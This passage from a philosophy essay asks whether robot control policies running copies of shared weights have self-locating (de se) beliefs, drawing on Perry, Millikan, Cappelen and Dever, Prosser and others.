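Adding time stamps would not preserve "now" as an indexical. The mechanism could attach a time to each "now" to keep "now (2 pm) it is raining" separate from "now (3 pm) it is not raining". But Ball points out that "now (2 pm)" then functions as a name for 2 pm, and its reference no longer depends on context.

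This argument is hardest to make for "I", because a person's "I" always refers to the same person and so can't cause such a mistake. Ball concedes this, but replies that examples with "now" are just as convincing as those with "I", so it would be odd if indexicals explained only the examples with "I". He also asks what could show that one person's thoughts about himself follow the same semantic rule as another person's.

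That question is difficult to answer about people, since nobody can compare the symbols in two heads, but it is easier for two copies of a policy, which have the same slot and the same weights. The slot also has the same effect on the commands in both copies. A single rule, that the slot describes whichever robot the copy controls, covers every installation. This makes the slot a plausible indexical, which Ball's human examples may not be.

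Robots can also make the mistake that Ball says "I" can't cause in a person. Suppose a copy controlling the YAM records "the gripper has a bent finger" in its memory. An engineer then switches the copy to the Franka, and it records "the gripper is holding a full kettle". A mechanism that combines the two records will conclude that a gripper with a bent finger is holding a full kettle, and the robot may put the kettle down unnecessarily. Engineers could prevent this by clearing the memory at every switch, so that the slot keeps the same reference throughout a run. Or they could replace the indexical with a name by storing each record under the robot's serial number, which is Ball's solution for "now".

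The argument hardly applies to a policy that only turns the current image into the next action, because such a policy keeps no records and so cannot combine two of them wrongly. Ball intends his constraint to cover minds that reason with maps or models as well as sentences, but it is still a constraint on reasoning, and a simple policy may not reason at all.

Millikan has another objection, which would apply even to the slot. In her view, even if everyone thought in the same inner language and each person's inner name for himself had the same form, that name would not be an indexical, because the thinker never has to work out whose head it is in. Only an outsider reading several people's thoughts would have to do that. Robots running copies of the same weights do share an inner code, and the outsider is an engineer reading their logs. To interpret the log entry "bent finger", she must check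 which robot it came from. The policy makes no such check, so on Millikan's view it has no indexical.

### The case for essential indexicals

These arguments about robots belong to a wider dispute about whether action requires indexical thoughts. José Luis Bermúdez has tried to turn Perry's examples into a proof that it does. Cappelen and Dever (2017) set out his argument and criticise it in a review of his book *Understanding 'I'*. Suppose a man called François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if he ducks. He still might not duck, because he might believe that he is not François. Bermúdez argues that a set of attitudes can't fully explain an action if someone could have them all and not act. He concludes that every explanation that refers to the agent only in the third person is incomplete, because the same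 confusion is always possible.

Cappelen and Dever reply that an explanation need not refer to the agent. Herman believes that his daughter Nora is in danger and that she will be safe if the door is closed, so he closes it. Neither belief is about Herman, so confusion about who Herman is would not affect the explanation.

They also think that Bermúdez demands too much of an explanation. Thirst and a belief about a glass of water explain why Alex picks up the glass, even though she would not have done so if someone had tied her to a chair. She also would not have picked it up if she had believed that lifting it would cause the torture of everyone on earth, but nobody concludes that the explanation must mention that she lacked this belief. This reply seems right, because the fact that an unusual belief would have stopped an action does not show that its absence was part of the explanation.

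Morgan (2018), in *Temporal indexicals are essential*, points out that the proof also assumes that the attitudes people express with "I" are themselves indexical. Millikan denies this. She accepts that a person needs a special way of representing herself, closely tied to her abilities to act, but regards it as something like a private proper name.

The critics find it harder to explain why two people with all the same third-person beliefs and desires can act differently. François ducks, for example, while his friend Anaïs runs for help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cappelen and Dever answer that the two have different "action inventories", so *François ducks* is an action available to François but not to Anaïs. Ofra Magidor similarly says that Jack runs by lifting Jack's legs, while Jill runs by lifting Jill's.

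The encyclopedia also describes two objections. Dilip Ninan points out that ducking is available to both François and Anaïs, so the inventory doesn't explain why only he ducks. Stephan Torre imagines that Anaïs has a magical power to make François duck but doesn't know about it. Making him duck is in her inventory, yet she presumably won't do it.

In a robot, an action inventory can be a physical part, such as a cable. Suppose two arms each run a copy of a network that plans for both arms, and both copies receive the same overhead video. Each copy outputs "left arm lifts, right arm waits", but the left arm's cable carries only the first half of this output and the right arm's cable carries only the second. The arms do different things although the copies are in identical states, and neither copy needs information about which arm it controls. Cappelen and Dever's model describes this design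 exactly.

But if each copy outputs commands for only one arm, their inputs or memories have to distinguish them, as at the doorway. Whether a copy needs self-locating information can therefore depend on the choice of output format, which is strange if the need is supposed to follow from the nature of action.

### Prosser's regress

Prosser gives a different argument for a special kind of state, one that doesn't depend on confused identities. In Prosser's example, a creature lives on a line and catches food with its tongue when the food is exactly one metre away. An observer predicting the catch would normally need to know where the creature is and where the food is. The creature needs only the distance between them, which it could get from the delay of an echo. Prosser calls its representation of the distance "first-person redundant", because adding a representation of the creature wouldn't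 change what the creature can do.

Suppose instead that an agent, S, has only the third-person information that a cup is to S's left. Anyone could have that information, and anyone using it to make S pick up the cup would first have to act on S. S would therefore need to represent how it is related to S. If that representation is also in the third person, the same problem recurs. The regress stops only at a state such as "the cup is to the left", in which S does not appear.

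A camera on a robot's wrist supplies information of this kind, because a cup's position in the image gives its position relative to the gripper. With an overhead camera, the policy usually has to locate both the cup and the gripper, and if the image shows two grippers, it also has to identify the one it controls.

The robot JP-B4 is a possible counterexample to Prosser's argument. Its program directly connects the third-person sentence "JP-B4 is leaking oil" to going to the repair shop, so the designer ended the regress with a line of code rather than another representation. But the robot still has to drive to the shop, and Anderson and Perlis acknowledge that it needs information about its own location to do so. Prosser's argument is therefore more convincing for steering and reaching than for the decision to set off.

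Prosser agrees with his opponents that indexicality is not what makes these states essential. He holds that "left" and "near" are not indexicals and that people could manage without indexical words. Perry later took a similar position. According to de Ponte, he replied to Cappelen and Dever in a 2019 book that indexicals were part of what he wanted to explain, not the explanation. The main participants thus largely agree that at some point information has to guide action without another act of identification. They disagree about whether the state at that point is a way of thinking about oneself.

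Magidor tries to show that an agent can act without even a thought about her own relation to the action. In her example, which Morgan discusses in *Islands of Perspectival Thought* (2023), she intends that Oxfam receive a donation and reaches into her pocket for a banknote. Her shoulder blade moves as required without her intending anything about it. Magidor suggests that the selection of means could become automatic at an even earlier stage, so that she needs no thought about herself either. A policy told that the cup should end up in the sink would be similar, because the network and controller would fill in everything about the arm.

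Morgan accepts this for "I" but not for "now". Explaining an action also requires explaining why the agent acts at one time and not another, and an intention that leaves out the present can't explain that. For most policies, the latest camera image determines which moment the policy responds to, much as the cable determines which arm it controls.

### Finding one's way with a map

A practical argument for self-locating thoughts comes from the use of maps. In one of Perry's examples, a man who wrote a hiking guide to a wilderness is lost beside a lake there. He knows which trail leads out from Gilmore Lake, but he doesn't move until he thinks "this is Gilmore Lake". The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 2008 that no improvement to a map can replace such a thought. If someone prints "the map-reader is here" on it, the user still has to think "I am the map-reader".

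Suppose two identical delivery robots stand in a hall at (2, 1) and (6, 1), measured in metres east and north, and both have to reach a door at (2, 5). The first should go 4 metres north, and the second 4 metres west and 4 metres north. If both robots run copies of one policy, a map showing only these positions isn't enough for either copy to choose a route. Each copy also needs input that identifies its own robot on the map and gives the direction that robot is facing.

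The source of the position determines whether the copy has to identify itself. Anderson and Perlis note that a satellite receiver on JP-B4 can deliver its output directly as JP-B4's location, because it never measures the location of anything else. A ceiling camera that tracks every robot in the hall produces a list of positions, so another process has to mark one as the robot's own. *Putting I-Thoughts to Work* draws the same distinction for people. A channel is "reflexive" for someone if it always carries information about that person, as the sense of one's own posture normally does. Mirrors and spoken sentences are not reflexive, so information from them has to be "anchored" to oneself before one can use it.

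Cappelen and Dever are not persuaded by arguments from location. Bermúdez explains the concept of oneself as an ability to connect a position relative to oneself with a position on a map. Cappelen and Dever object that people are worse at this in a strange city but no worse at acting. Someone opening a refrigerator doesn't need a map, and strictly speaking needs only the position of her hand relative to the door. In their view, the hand is just another object that has to reach the door.

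This works for reaching, but it doesn't solve the problem of the two dots. A central dispatcher could solve it by calculating both routes and sending each robot its own. Both robots would then reach the door without any part of the system containing the thought "that one is me". Defenders of the map argument can reply that the dispatcher moves the robots, whereas someone who navigates moves herself. They would be right that a copy working alone from the ceiling camera's list has to pick out its own robot, but the example doesn't show that all movement by map requires this.

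### Criteria for a belief about oneself

The dispute offers no agreed test for robots, but it suggests some criteria. One is that the subject could have correct information about the wrong robot. This must differ from having wrong information about the right robot, as when a policy controlling a YAM receives the label "Kinova". Many philosophers think that some knowledge of oneself is immune to such misidentification, since a person who feels a toothache apparently can't be wrong about whose tooth hurts. Cappelen and Dever reply that a surgeon could connect one person's pain centres to another person's teeth. To create a similar mix-up in robots, an engineer only has to swap two robots' sensor cables.

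A belief should also be useful for more than one task. *Putting I-Thoughts to Work* gives the example of a pupil whose teacher shouts "Please, leave the room!" The pupil thinks "he is talking to me" and leaves. The same thought could also have led him to stay in defiance or to wonder when the teacher would stop bullying him. The paper uses this flexibility to argue that Millikan ties a self-name too directly to dispositions to act, because thoughts about oneself often lead to other thoughts first.

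A further criterion is the ability to combine the thought with other information, as the pupil does with where the door is. The last criterion is a contrast between oneself and others. The pupil represents classmates whom the teacher might have meant, just as JP-B4 has a name for KQ-C5.

| Source of information | Could be about the wrong robot | Useful in many tasks | Combines with other information | Contrasts self with others |
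|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wiring | No | Yes, but not as information in the network | No | No |
| Visual cues | Only if another robot is in view | Possibly | Little evidence | Only if the policy treats one visible robot as its own |
| Robot label | Yes, if robots in a team can swap labels | Yes | Possibly, in a language model | In some teams |
| Estimate from movement | Yes, if there are several candidates | Usually one skill | Little evidence | Sometimes |

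Crossed motor cables can send a command to the wrong arm, but a network with no state about which arm it controls can't be mistaken about it. Fixed wiring is therefore not a belief about the body, even though it affects every task. Little changes if we ask what the whole robot believes, rather than just the network. The controller's file of link lengths then counts as the robot's own information, but it normally describes one arm without contrasting it with any other.

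Visual cues usually indicate a kind of robot. A policy that mistakes a repainted Franka for another model has identified the correct robot but is wrong about its model. The misidentification criterion matters when two similar arms appear in one picture and the policy might track the wrong one. Even then, a probe that finds the robot's identity in the network does not show that the policy combines it with anything else.

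A label is more like a belief about oneself when robots work in a team and each runs its own copy of the network. If an installer swaps the labels "left arm" and "right arm", each copy may take on the other robot's job, which is closer to mistaken identity than to a wrong setting. The NVIDIA version of MAWAM also had a code for each robot, but one network used all the codes to plan for the whole team. That network distinguished the robots without treating any of them as itself, so telling robots apart does not always involve telling self from others.

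Estimates from movement vary the most in how well they meet these criteria. RMA's eight numbers help a robot walk on a slippery surface, but they don't separate slippery feet from a slippery floor, so they don't even distinguish the body from the ground. Nico, the humanoid that classified its reflection as itself, could have been wrong about which moving thing was its own arm. Nico's result meets the criteria best, although the robot only had to classify motion and did not have to use the answer for anything else.

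An experiment closer to the messy shopper case would test all four criteria together. An overhead video shows two identical arms, one marked with red tape. The policy receives the message "the arm with red tape has a cracked gripper and must not lift more than a kilogram". To use this message, the policy would have to move, see that the taped arm follows its commands, and conclude that the warning is about its own arm. It should then refuse to lift a full kettle, ask the other arm for help with it, and still accept an empty cup. If the experimenter moved the tape to the other arm in view of the camera, the policy should still treat its own gripper as cracked. A general-purpose language model controlling an arm might pass, because it can already combine written messages with camera images.

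### Verdicts that depend on the theory

On some theories, even a policy that passed would not have a *de se* belief. Cappelen and Dever would say that it had formed beliefs about an arm and acted on them, as it might with any other object, and that these beliefs belonged to no special category. Millikan would accept that the policy had an inner name for itself but deny that the name was indexical.

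On other theories, a policy can much more easily count as having a belief about itself. Lewis analyses all belief as ascribing a property to oneself, so even believing that grass is green means ascribing to oneself the property of living in a world where it is. If a policy has any beliefs, then on Lewis's theory it has *de se* beliefs, and the label adds only one more. Prosser's theory has a similar result for a policy with only a wrist camera. Its representation of the cup as 10 cm ahead leaves out the gripper but is still about the gripper's relation to the cup, which makes it first-person in his sense. He also counts a system as having a belief if assuming that it has one helps to explain what it does.

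*Putting I-Thoughts to Work* sets a higher standard, because it treats the concept of oneself as a way to combine information from different channels for use in inference. Neither a label that only changes the commands nor an estimate that only adjusts a gait meets this standard. Anderson and Perlis's standard is somewhere in between. The label slot has the connection to action that they require, but it cannot do what JP-B4 does when it files one fact under its own name and another under KQ-C5's.

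The answer for fixed wiring varies least across these theories. If the subject is the running copy, none of them counts the cable's route as one of that copy's beliefs, although the route determines which arm the copy's commands move.
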